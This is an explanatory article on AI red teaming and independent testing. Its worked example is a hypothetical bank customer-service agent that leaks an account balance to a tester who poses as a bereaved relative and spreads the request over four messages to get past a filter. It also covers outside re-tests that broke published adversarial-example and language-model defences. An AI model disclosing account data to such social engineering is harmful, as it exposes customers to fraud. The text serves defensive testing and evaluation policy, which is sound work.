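# Named reviewers and independent red teams in AI testing

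## Who does what in an AI red-team exercise

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its operator's permission, to find its failures before criminals or customers do. The red team carries out the attacks, and the blue team builds, runs and repairs the system's defences. An engagement is one agreed exercise with a scope, dates, rules and a final report. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described one form of red teaming in which testers learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly to get it to do that, changing strategy as they go.

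A red-team exercise ends with claims that the system failed in a certain way or that nobody could make it fail. How far an outside reader can believe those claims depends a good deal on who ran the tests, who checked the results, and what those people stood to lose. Two proposals address this. One is to name the testers and reviewers in the report, so that someone can be asked to explain a judgement. The other is to include among them some people who did not help build the defences.

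### One finding, from first attempt to repair

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent. The agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) with access to the bank's software, so it can look up balances, block cards and change contact details. The bank's own safety team built a filter, a separate program that checks every message customers and the agent send each other and blocks any that break the bank's rules. One rule is that nobody can learn anything about an account before passing an identity check. The safety team is the blue team, which monitors the filter's logs and fixes the filter.

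An operator is the human who runs the tests, or who starts and supervises the software that runs them and is responsible for what it does. The operator at the bank works with test accounts. She asks for the balance of an account that is not hers, and the filter blocks the message. She rewords it, and the filter blocks it again. Then she poses as the daughter of a customer who has died and spreads the request over four messages, each harmless on its own. The agent gives her the balance. She repeats the four messages in twenty new conversations and gets the balance in six of them.

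She writes up a finding, which is a claimed failure together with the evidence someone else would need to check it. That evidence includes all twenty conversations (even the fourteen failed attempts), the versions of the agent and the filter, and the settings. The finding is still only a claim at this point, because the agent may have made up the number, as language models sometimes do.

The reviewer is the human who checks the finding and vouches for the conclusion. He repeats the conversations, compares the agent's figure with the real balance on the test account, and reads the bank's rule to see whether it makes an exception for bereaved relatives. He might also run the attack with the filter off. CSET proposed comparing guarded and unguarded versions whenever an exercise is meant to test guardrails. Here, if the agent gives out the balance just as often without the filter, the filter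 does nothing against this attack. A claim that the red team found no failure also needs a reviewer, because somebody has to judge whether the operator tried hard enough for a clean result to mean much.

A confirmed finding goes to the risk owner, the named person at the bank who must get it fixed or accept the remaining risk. She asks the safety team to make the filter check whole conversations. The operator then attacks again, using the old wording and new variants, and checks that genuine customers with questions about a bereavement still get an answer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends much the same sequence: track the issue, rank it by risk, fix it, and verify that the fix causes no new problems. It warns that without these steps, red teaming is done only for show.

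A red team can test well and still achieve very little if nobody has to act on its findings. Micah Zenko, who interviewed over 200 people for his book on red teaming, gives an example in *Red Team*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a book launch. The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a red team after the Lockerbie bombing, and in the mid-1990s its members ran covert smuggling tests on airport security. By Zenko's account, they got through everywhere they wanted to with rudimentary tactics and reported how they did it up the chain of command. The agency could send an airline a letter of correction or a small fine, which arbitration then cut to almost nothing. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the head of the team, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower. Zenko conceded that acting on the findings might not have prevented the attacks. But by his account, the team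 had the skill and the evidence, and nobody who received its reports had to either fix the weaknesses or sign for leaving them unfixed.

### From war games to language models

The colours come from military war games. Majumdar and colleagues traced them to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game of the Prussian army, in which they say blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy, though that detail is hard to confirm. The Cold War use is better established. In simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States.

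Kriegsspiel also had an umpire. In the version the Prussian king endorsed in 1824, players wrote down their orders, and the umpire moved the pieces and worked out each side's losses. Computer security exercises still have this role, now called the white team. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the white team as a neutral group that referees the exercise.

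A referee is of little use if the side being tested can overrule him. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, describes a war game that Japanese naval staff held in May 1942 to test their plans for Midway. When the umpires ruled against the Japanese side, the presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set their rulings aside. Someone also asked how the carrier force would respond if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, as they later did at Midway. The answer was vague, and nobody did anything about it.

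According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists for similar work. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red team" unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

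"Blue" has acquired a second meaning, which can mislead. The Defense Science Board uses it for the owner of whatever activity the red team challenges. NIST also uses it for defenders, but adds a second sense, a team that examines a customer's network because the customer wants an independent technical review. The bank's safety team is blue only in the defenders' sense, because it built what it examines and a team of NIST's second kind did not.

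### What AI changed

A stolen password normally gives the same result each time someone tries it, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random. That is why the operator's four messages worked in six conversations and failed in fourteen. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises red teams to design engagements that capture this variation, for instance through randomised testing.

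Suppose the attack on the bank works 30 per cent of the time and the runs are independent. An operator who tries it once will miss the vulnerability 70 per cent of the time, and one who tries it five times will still miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Tests of a repair can miss a remaining weakness in the same way. If the new filter cuts the success rate to 5 per cent, twenty fresh attempts will all fail about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and the bank may close the finding even though a persistent attacker could still succeed in an afternoon.

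In AI testing, people often have to debate what counts as a failure. Suppose the bank's agent tells a customer that a fee "will probably be refunded" when the bank's policy is never to refund it. A lawyer may see a misleading promise, and an engineer a clumsy attempt to be polite. Failures are easier to identify in physical security tests, such as those Zenko mentioned at the Council on Foreign Relations, in which US government testers got fake explosives and guns past airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts. CSET, reporting on a December 2024 workshop, found no settled definition of what it means to "break" a model and no agreed best practice for trying. It also noted that a company's predictions about the harm its model might do affect who sits on the red team, which scenarios they test and what the developers do afterwards. A reviewer of a network break-in mostly confirms a fact, but a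 reviewer of an AI finding often has to make a judgment, so it is reasonable to ask who he is and whom he works for.

The risk owner's position is different too. Small code changes often fix a conventional software flaw, but many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues noted that researchers have spent over a decade on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an image classifier, with little progress in making classifiers robust. A risk owner for an AI system should therefore expect to accept and contain more risks than she can remove. The difference is one of degree, because conventional computing also has flaws that cannot be fixed. Sinha and colleagues gave the example of Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors.

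Researchers dispute how much of cybersecurity red teaming carries over to AI. Sinha and colleagues argued that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of it. They reviewed 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, and found that no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component and no AI paper reported a pre-engagement stage, the preparation before an attack. Their opponents argue that AI differs enough to need its own centres for disclosing flaws, and that borrowing the wrong structure could stifle a young field. The bank's case supports Sinha and colleagues on what to test, since their main point is that attackers target the weakest link whether or not it is AI. The best fix there may be account software that refuses to release a balance until the caller has passed the identity check, rather than a change to the model or the filter.

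### Independence, accountability, expertise and transparency

People who call for "independent" testing often want several things, and a test can have any of them without the others. Independence itself is freedom from ties to the builders that could bias a judgement. Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain a judgement to someone who can impose consequences. Expertise is the knowledge needed to find or recognise a failure. Transparency means that outsiders can see who tested, how they did it and what they found.

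If a stranger posts the four-message trick online under a pseudonym, the stranger appears independent of the bank, although a pseudonym can hide a competitor or a former employee. Nobody can ask the stranger for the missing transcripts or impose consequences if the story is false. If the engineer who designed the filter tests it and signs the report instead, he is accountable, because his manager can question or dismiss him. He probably knows the filter better than anyone, but he is not independent of it.

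A red team can be independent and accountable while keeping its work confidential. The Defense Science Board admired a Navy programme, dating from the early 1970s, that looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union might exploit in American missile submarines. The programme was free to criticise, and it answered directly to a senior official who sat outside the submarine programme's management line and could order corrections. The board counted leaking findings to outsiders among the typical ways red teams fail, and its phrase "independence with accountability" includes a duty to keep the process confidential. Because this accountability is to a superior, a bank's customers don't benefit from it unless somebody publishes the findings.

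Red-team members are sometimes chosen because they lack expertise. In 1992 an earlier task force of the Defense Science Board worried that crude countermeasures to American missile defences were not getting enough attention. The US missile-defence organisation responded by setting up a red team whose members had no special knowledge of the subject. For each mission, about half a dozen young officers and government civilians with recent engineering degrees and no classified information about the defence had to design a countermeasure and often build it. Several of their devices reached flight tests. The team was not fully independent, because the organisation it was challenging also ran the programme, and the board could not tell whether the results had much influence on missile defence.

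The bank could be transparent, publishing every transcript and every tester's name, even if all the testers came from its own safety team. Readers could then check each conversation, but they would not see the attacks that the filter's builders never thought of.

### Four ties that can compromise independence

The ties that matter for a tester or a reviewer are these:

1. Having built the defence. Zenko's version, at the Council on Foreign Relations, was "you can't grade your own homework".
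2. Sharing a manager with the people who built it, so that a damaging finding lands on the desk of someone who also decides the tester's pay and promotion.
3. Being paid by the builders or their employer, whether through a salary or a contractor's fee.
4. Hoping to be hired by them later.

The ties that compromise a red team member's independence often overlap. The Defense Science Board described a red team engineer who has trouble challenging the Chief Engineer because he used to work under him and will do so again. The reporting line and the hope of a future job both discourage him from speaking up, even if he never worked on the system being tested.

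At the bank, the safety team has the first three ties. A colleague from the fraud department did not build the filter, but the bank pays her, and she and the safety team share a boss at some level; it matters how far up that boss is. An outside security firm has no boss in common with the safety team, but the bank is paying it and it would like another contract next year. A graduate student who tests the agent for free may have applied for a job at the bank. Any of these people might report honestly. Their ties are a reason to ask questions, and readers can only ask about ties that someone has disclosed.

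The Defense Science Board named capture by the bureaucracy and too little contact with the blue team (the defenders) as separate causes of red team failure. It said a red team that never speaks to the defenders ends up as "just another sideline critic".

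## Why the builders of a defence should not be its only testers

The bank's safety team tested its filter before the operator saw it. Even if the team tested honestly and hard, with hundreds of abusive messages in several languages, it would probably still have missed the four-message trick because of the blind-spot problem. The engineers had designed the filter to read one message at a time, so they thought of and tried attacks that fit into one message.

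Now suppose that, three days before launch, one engineer did think of spreading a request over several messages. He tried the attack twice, failed both times, and stopped. The attack succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so two failures in a row are about as likely as not. The incentive problem is that his bonus and his team's launch date depended on a clean result, so he had a reason to stop early and nothing to gain from a third attempt.

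Testers who share the builders' ideas and testers who share their stake in the launch are two problems that need different remedies. A colleague from the fraud department would bring new ideas, but the bank pays her too. A consultant trained by the filter's designer may have no stake in the launch and still think of the same attacks as the designer. Policy documents tend to stress the incentive problem. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, warns that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

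### What outsiders found when they re-tested published defences

The best evidence comes from image classifiers and the adversarial examples that fool them. Researchers who propose a defence usually report the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly while an attacker alters each image within a fixed limit, often about 3 per cent of each pixel's colour range. A weak attack inflates this score, so it depends on how hard the tester tried to break the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas its builder has to show that no attack can succeed.

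"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" re-tested nine defences from papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven of the defences interfered with the standard tests without making the classifier much harder to fool. The re-testers got past six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's builders had set for an attacker.

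Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did the same for thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and circumvented them all. Builders had improved their testing in the meantime. In 2017 almost none tried an attack designed against their own defence, in 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all did.

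The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of images classified correctly under attack. The data and the permitted alterations differ between rows, so the defences cannot be ranked.

| Defence | Re-test | Builders' figure | Re-measured figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel colours in steps, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning up or rebuilding the image first | 2018 | over 60% | 0% |
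| Resizing and padding the image at random | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Shifting the image towards more typical ones | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Combining models trained on different tasks | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Combining models trained to differ from one another | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the image with other images | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
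| Adding a separate detector for each class of image | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Adversarial training means training a classifier on altered images until it labels them correctly. In the two rows that mention it, the builders added an idea of their own to adversarial training and believed this improved the defence, but the re-testers found the combination weaker than adversarial training alone.

Both defences that survived re-testing in 2018 were forms of adversarial training, and their builders had tested them properly. One group had tested its defence with a strong attack and claimed only 16 per cent accuracy; the re-test gave 15. Builders can therefore produce sound figures, but a reader in 2018 would have had trouble telling them from unsound ones. Another group at the same conference claimed an unsound 80 per cent, and it too had tested its own work.

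Language-model defences have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve recent ones, most of them in over 90 per cent of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For images, adversarial training still holds up in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly to larger models and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

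### How much of the gap comes from independence

Independence may not explain the whole gap between the two columns, because the re-testers differed from the builders in other ways. They chose which defences to attack and could spend as long as they liked on the attacks, while a builder has to invent, train and attack a defence before the same deadline. They were also unusually skilled. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three re-tests, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote two.

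The choice of targets probably explains the least. Athalye and colleagues took every accepted ICLR paper of that year that fitted their criteria, leaving out two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on all of them. A subtler kind of selection happens earlier, because high scores help a paper get into a conference. If honest groups measure robustness with some error, those that overestimate it are more likely to be published, and a re-test of accepted papers will then find inflated figures even if no builder was biased.

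A lack of skill is harder to rule out as the reason builders miss weaknesses in their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues found that existing tools were enough to break the defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the builders had tried, but it may take an expert to know which simple thing to try. For the models trained to differ from one another, they started with the builders' own evaluation code. They changed its settings and let it run longer, which brought the score down from 48 to 10 per cent before they tried anything else. The builders had the means to find this out. They may have stopped because the result pleased them or because they didn't know the test was unfinished, and the numbers don't show which.

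Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, come closest to removing the re-tester's skill from the comparison. They built an automatic test with no settings to adjust and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower score than the builders had reported in all but two cases, or all but one with a version that needed slightly more computation. For 13 models the score fell by more than 10 per cent. Nobody tuned the test for a particular defence, so improvisation cannot explain those drops.

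That result also weakens the case for outside testers, because the builders could have run the same program themselves. A good standard test would have closed part of the gap, but not all of it, without an independent tester. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the automatic test had covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and that on two of those it succeeded only partly where their own attacks succeeded completely. It could not be applied to many of the others, such as defences that try to detect altered images. They also observed that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Once a standard test is public, builders will design with it in mind, and passing it will be weaker evidence that a defence works.

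Some of the details look like blind spots. By 2020 builders were trying to attack their own defences, but many reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In 2018, the builders of the random-resizing defence had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The re-testers then carried out an attack over a wide range of the defence's random choices and brought its score to zero. Builders may also miss a warning sign in their own results. The colour-recoding defence scored 80 per cent against an attacker who knew everything about it and 67 per cent against one who worked from a different model. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the higher score against the better-informed attacker should have worried the builders.

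The re-testers had an incentive too, since a paper that breaks thirteen defences attracts more attention than one that confirms them. This bias does less harm than the builders' bias, because a successful attack is easy to check. Tramèr and colleagues offered the altered images to the builders of all thirteen defences, and the builders of twelve replied and confirmed the results. When a tester reports that no attack worked, there is no similar evidence to check, so the tester's incentives matter most in that case.

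A direct measurement would give builders and equally skilled outsiders the same defence and the same number of hours, then compare what they found. None of these re-tests did that, so although they give readers strong reason not to rely on a builder's figure alone, they are much weaker evidence of how much of the error came from blind spots, incentives or inexperience.

### Independent checking in software

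Software engineers have tried to measure the effect of a separate team more directly. In independent verification and validation, a team other than the developers checks requirements, design and code during development. NASA requires it for its most critical missions. The evidence on whether it pays for itself is mixed.

Page's *Methodology Evaluation* describes an experiment at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that compared four projects writing ground software for satellites. Two had a separate verification team, and two similar projects from a year and a half to two years earlier did not. A typical project took about eight staff-years and produced 57,000 lines of code. The expected benefit was finding errors early, because the cost of fixing an error roughly doubled for each development phase that it remained in the software. The researchers chose seven measures and set thresholds for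 success, which included halving the share of errors found after the start of acceptance testing, the last round of checks before handover, and cutting the relative cost of fixing those late errors by 20 to 25 per cent.

*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the separate team neither helped the overall process nor improved the product. With only two projects on each side of the comparison, a modest benefit could have been hidden by ordinary differences between projects. The verification team was also small, at about 15 per cent of the development effort, and Page expected a team of that size to miss simple errors in the detail of a design. Still, the laboratory did not find the large improvements that advocates of the practice said it would deliver.

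A later study, funded by another NASA centre, found the opposite. In *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), two groups built a product from the same requirements, but only one had an independent verification team. That group detected errors earlier and took significantly less time to remove them, and its product was substantially more robust in a test of correct operation. The shared requirements make this a cleaner comparison than Goddard's, but with only one group on each side, a difference in programming skill could also explain the results.

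Neither study isolates the effect of independence. In both, the independent team was also an additional team, and a second group of the developers' own colleagues might have caught as much. The studies also concern ordinary errors, which don't adapt to the people looking for them. For AI red teaming, the practical question is how much a second team's contribution depends on whether it thinks like the first.

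### How many flaws a second team leaves behind

Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each of two teams misses any given flaw with probability q. Let r be the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, learning that one team missed a flaw says nothing about whether the other did. When r is 1, they miss exactly the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is how often two teams would both miss if their misses were uncorrelated. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation. It equals the covariance of the misses, which is the correlation r times the variance of each team's misses, q(1 − q). If the teams have different miss rates, q₁ and q₂, the formula becomes q₁q₂ + r·√(q₁(1 − q₁)·q₂(1 − q₂)).

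Suppose the bank's safety team misses 40 per cent of the 100 flaws. The table shows how many would remain after a second team's tests, for several possible second teams.

| Second team | Misses on its own | r | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 |
| Another inside team with similar habits | 40% | 0.5 | 28 |
| An equally good team with unrelated misses | 40% | 0 | 16 |
| A weaker outside team | 50% | 0 | 20 |
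| A weaker outside team with some shared habits | 50% | 0.2 | 25 |
| An outside team that knows little about the system | 80% | 0 | 32 |

Adding the weaker outside team leaves 20 flaws unfound, while adding the second inside team leaves 28, even though the inside team is better at finding flaws. With r at 0, the outsiders could miss as many as 70 per cent of flaws and still add as much as the second inside team (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28). This is the main argument for paying outside testers who are less skilled than the staff.

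The outside team's advantage depends on a low r, and r is rarely 0 even between teams that have never met, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose every team misses 10 per cent of the easy half of the flaws and 70 per cent of the hard half, or 40 per cent overall. Two teams that have never met will then miss about 25 of the same 100 flaws, giving an r of about 0.38. If the weaker outside team's r rises above roughly a third while the second inside team's r stays at 0.5, the second inside team becomes the better choice. The values here are made up, and the re-tests do not supply real ones.

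One group of builders in the 2020 re-test reported that their defence had withstood an impressive list of attacks, but three of the attacks were so alike that if one failed, the others probably would too. Croce and Hein named this lack of variety as a cause of poor evaluations. When a red-team report lists forty attacks, a reader should ask how many different ideas they represent.

Incentives can raise q, the miss rate, because a flaw that a team finds and then explains away goes unfixed and so counts as a miss. If the safety team explains away a quarter of what it finds, its miss rate rises from 40 to 55 per cent. If a second inside team has the same habit and r is 0.5, the two teams together leave about 43 flaws, slightly more than a single candid team would have left.

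### Insiders know where to look

The strongest objection to outside testing is that outsiders don't know the system. The engineer who built the bank's filter knows that it reads messages one at a time. An outsider may take a week to discover this, or may never discover it and spend the whole engagement rewording single messages. NTIA acknowledged that a developer's own assessment benefits from access to relevant material, and in 2024 it judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones. The arithmetic also supports the objection, since an outside team that misses 80 per cent of flaws for lack of knowledge leaves 32, and a second inside team would have been the better purchase.

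Outside testers can be given the builders' knowledge of a defence without having to accept their conclusion that it works. The researchers who re-tested defences in 2020 had the source code of every defence they attacked, which the builders had either published or supplied on request, and they had the trained models for several. They read the builders' explanations of why a defence should work, but treated them as claims to check. When discussing one complicated defence, they remarked that understanding what the code does is often more useful than understanding the theory behind it. In another case, the main text and appendix of the builders' paper described their toughest test differently, and the re-testers could tell only from the code which version the builders had run.

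At the bank, knowledge would include the filter's code, its logs, and an engineer who answers questions. The verdict is the safety team's ranking of the risks and its opinion that attacks over several messages are too far-fetched to bother with. The list of attacks the team has already tried falls between the two, since it saves the outsiders from repeating work but also steers them towards the builders' way of thinking. The outsiders should write down their own plan of attack before they see the verdict, and it makes sense for them to wait until then to read the list too.

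Even a careful briefing will pass on some of the builders' habits, but it can still be worthwhile. If it cuts the outsiders' miss rate from 80 to 50 per cent and raises r from 0 to 0.2, the number of flaws left falls from 32 to 25. Giving outsiders code and logs also raises problems of secrecy and control, which any arrangement for deeper access, such as METR's 2026 pilot at Anthropic, has to settle beforehand.

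The builders' own testing is still useful. They can test every day, at little cost, before an outsider has signed a contract, and NTIA expected independent assessments to usually start from self-assessments. Software companies warned the agency that compulsory publication would make firms examine themselves less thoroughly. To reduce that risk, a bank could give its safety team's frank notes to the outside testers in confidence and publish the outsiders' conclusions.

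### Purple teaming

In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together. At the bank, the operator would sit beside an engineer from the safety team. She would send the four messages while he watched the filter's logs and saw it pass each one as harmless. Once they had agreed on a change and he had made it, she would attack again the same afternoon. If she worked alone, the engineer might wait weeks for her report and then spend days trying to reproduce the problem.

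Majumdar and colleagues describe red teaming in general as a collaborative process in which people can admit blind spots and bad assumptions without blame. They object to treating it as a contest to collect "gotcha" findings. They recommend that a dedicated blue team work with the red team from development until the system is retired. They also mention "violet teaming", which combines the red team's search for risks with the blue team's work on solutions.

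Purple teaming saves time and teaches both sides. The engineer sees what an attack looks like in his logs, which may help him recognise the next one. The operator learns how the filter works, so she wastes fewer attempts. She is also less likely to report a failure that isn't one, because the engineer knows the system and can correct her. The Defense Science Board's warning about red teams that never speak to the defenders also supports purple teaming.

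The drawback is that the operator gradually becomes one of the builders. After a week she knows why the safety team made each choice and finds most of them reasonable, so she starts to miss the kinds of problems they miss. If she suggested the new rule for whole conversations, she also has a reason to hope that it works. Both problems from the start of this section then apply to her, regardless of who employs her. It is also harder for her to write a damning finding about people she has got to know personally.

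The order of work can limit the damage. The operator first attacks alone, with the builders' knowledge, and records her findings. Then she and the engineer repair the filter together. Someone who took no part in the repair runs the final test, because the repair has in effect tuned the filter to the first operator's attacks. Athalye and colleagues compared a final attack on a finished defence to scoring a model on test data, which developers keep out of training so that the score shows how the model handles new examples.

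Bringing in a new tester costs money, and a small organisation may have only one person who can do the job. In that case, the report can at least separate the attacks she ran before she started helping to build the defence from those she ran afterwards.

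## Choosing a red team: distance from the builders and what the rules require

Once the bank decides that somebody besides its safety team should attack the agent, it can choose people from elsewhere in the bank, a competitor, a security firm, a non-profit, the government or the general public. AI developers have used testers from all six groups.

| Who attacks | Answers to | Who pays | Usual access | Example | How it tends to fail |
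|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the developer | A manager in the same company | The developer | Unreleased models, code and colleagues | Microsoft's AI red team; Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | A shared boss wants to launch |
| A rival developer | Its own management | Each company funds its own tests | The other company's released models, with some safeguards relaxed | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Rivals think alike, and each has reasons to be too harsh or too kind |
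| Hired experts or a hired firm | The client | The developer | Whatever the contract grants, often an early version | OpenAI's external red teamers | The client sets the task |
| A non-profit evaluator | Its own board | Mostly donors | Whatever the developer agrees to | METR | The developer restricts time or information |
| A government institute | A government department | Taxpayers | Early versions, by agreement with the developer | The UK and US institutes | Priorities change with the government, and most systems never get a test |
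| The public | Nobody | Volunteers themselves, or a prize fund | The released product | DEF CON, 2023 | Few attackers know the system, and silence proves little |

### From the next department to the general public

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and said in January 2025 that the team had attacked more than 100 generative AI products. Anthropic announced its Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024 with a narrower job: to look for ways the company's methods of making models safe could fail. Internal teams like these can read the code, try a model long before release and question the engineers who wrote its safety filters.

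How independent such a team is depends on where its reporting line meets the builders'. A fraud analyst at the bank can expose the safety team's mistakes without much fear if the two departments share only the chief executive, but has little independence in practice if both report to the executive who promised the agent by spring.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. The testers had not built the models they tested, and few people knew more about how such models go wrong. But the models were already on sale, so no finding could delay a launch. The two companies were also competitors testing each other, so either might soften its report in the hope of similar treatment or sharpen it to win customers, and a reader would struggle to tell which had happened. Staff also move between the large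 AI companies and read the same papers, so a tester from one is probably more likely than an outsider to miss what another missed. The bank can hardly use this option anyway, because it would have to show a competitor how its accounts work.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to attack it. They knew about subjects, such as chemistry and law, in which a software company has limited expertise. That September, OpenAI invited applications for a standing network of such experts. Consultancies are now entering the market too. Anthropic has teamed up with Accenture to build an evaluation practice, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

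Hiring an outsider does not always buy an independent test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, distinguishes three jobs that outsiders do:

- Confirmation: they check the developer's own tests, for instance by re-running those with surprising results or results close to a danger threshold.
- Robustness: they choose their own methods, and may try to get around the safeguards.
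- Supplementation: they lend the developer skills or staff that it lacks.

A chemist who writes questions for the developer's own test is doing supplementation, so for that job she is one of the builders, even though she works for someone else. If the bank pays a security firm to send another thousand messages from the safety team's list, the firm may catch mistakes in how the team ran its tests, but it will still miss the four-message trick. To get new ideas, the bank has to let the firm choose its own attacks.

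Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which is funded mostly by donations, do not depend on developers' fees, but they do need developers' permission. Kalkar and colleagues, who all belong to a foundation for independent evaluation and so have an interest in the field's growth, argue that outside testing now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, what the public learns and how people interpret the results. Embedded assessments, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, give outsiders deeper access, but the developer still decides whether to grant it.

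Government institutes bring knowledge that companies can't get by hiring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of NIST. In late 2024 the two institutes, then under earlier names, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI argues that state-backed testers are uniquely able to assess national security risks. The Frontier Model Forum partly agrees, since it considers outside assessors especially helpful in classified areas where developers may lack the data.

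The experts who led the drafting of the EU's rules for advanced models noted in 2025 that AISI has no law to enforce. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of those rules. They admired how the British institute recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering unusually high pay for government work. Such recruits know how the builders work, and perhaps bring some of the builders' habits with them. A government can also change what it wants its testers to do. In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "Safety" from their names. An institute also can't test everything. In its first year AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, so it would not have tested a bank's customer-service agent.

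At DEF CON in 2023, over 2,000 members of the public attacked models from several companies. A crowd that size brings more varied ideas than any hired team, and most of its members have no ties to the builders. They also know nothing about the filter and see only what the company has released. The bank's customers will test the agent whether or not the bank invites them, and a prize for reporting failures gives them a reason to tell the bank first. An unclaimed prize might mean that the agent is secure, or that no skilled attacker tried.

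### What developers have to do

Few rules settle the choice for a developer. This was the position in early October 2026:

| Rule | Status | Must outsiders test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Yes, with two exceptions |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Measure 1.3 | Voluntary | No, if staff who did not develop the system assess it |
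| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | No; an outsider audits compliance |
| California SB 813 | Law; state criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register by 2029 | No |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | It would require an outside assessment every six months |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 | No legal duty |

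The most demanding text is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The part on outside testing applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable on the European market, and its drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but CSET describes the incentive as strong because regulators will assume that a company which keeps to the Code also complies with the Act. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's power to enforce the Act against these companies started on August 2, 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

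Under Appendix 3.5, signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to the signatories' internal tests. To qualify, evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, maintain proper information security, and promise to protect confidential information. None of these conditions concerns ties to the developer, so the word "independent" is the only part of the requirement that addresses them.

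A developer may do without outsiders if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. Appendix 2.2 sets out three conditions for this:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
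3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable ground, that points to a material increase in risk.

This will rarely excuse a new flagship, which normally outperforms its predecessor, but it could excuse a smaller or cheaper model. The developer makes the comparison itself, which is a weakness. It has to leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but the people who missed a flaw in the old model may miss it again in the new one. Outside testers need not have examined the old model either. Any model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can be used for comparison, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

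The other exception covers a developer that looks for qualified outsiders but fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still has nobody, it may go ahead without them, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do this work to a high standard, so developers could rely on this exception quite often.

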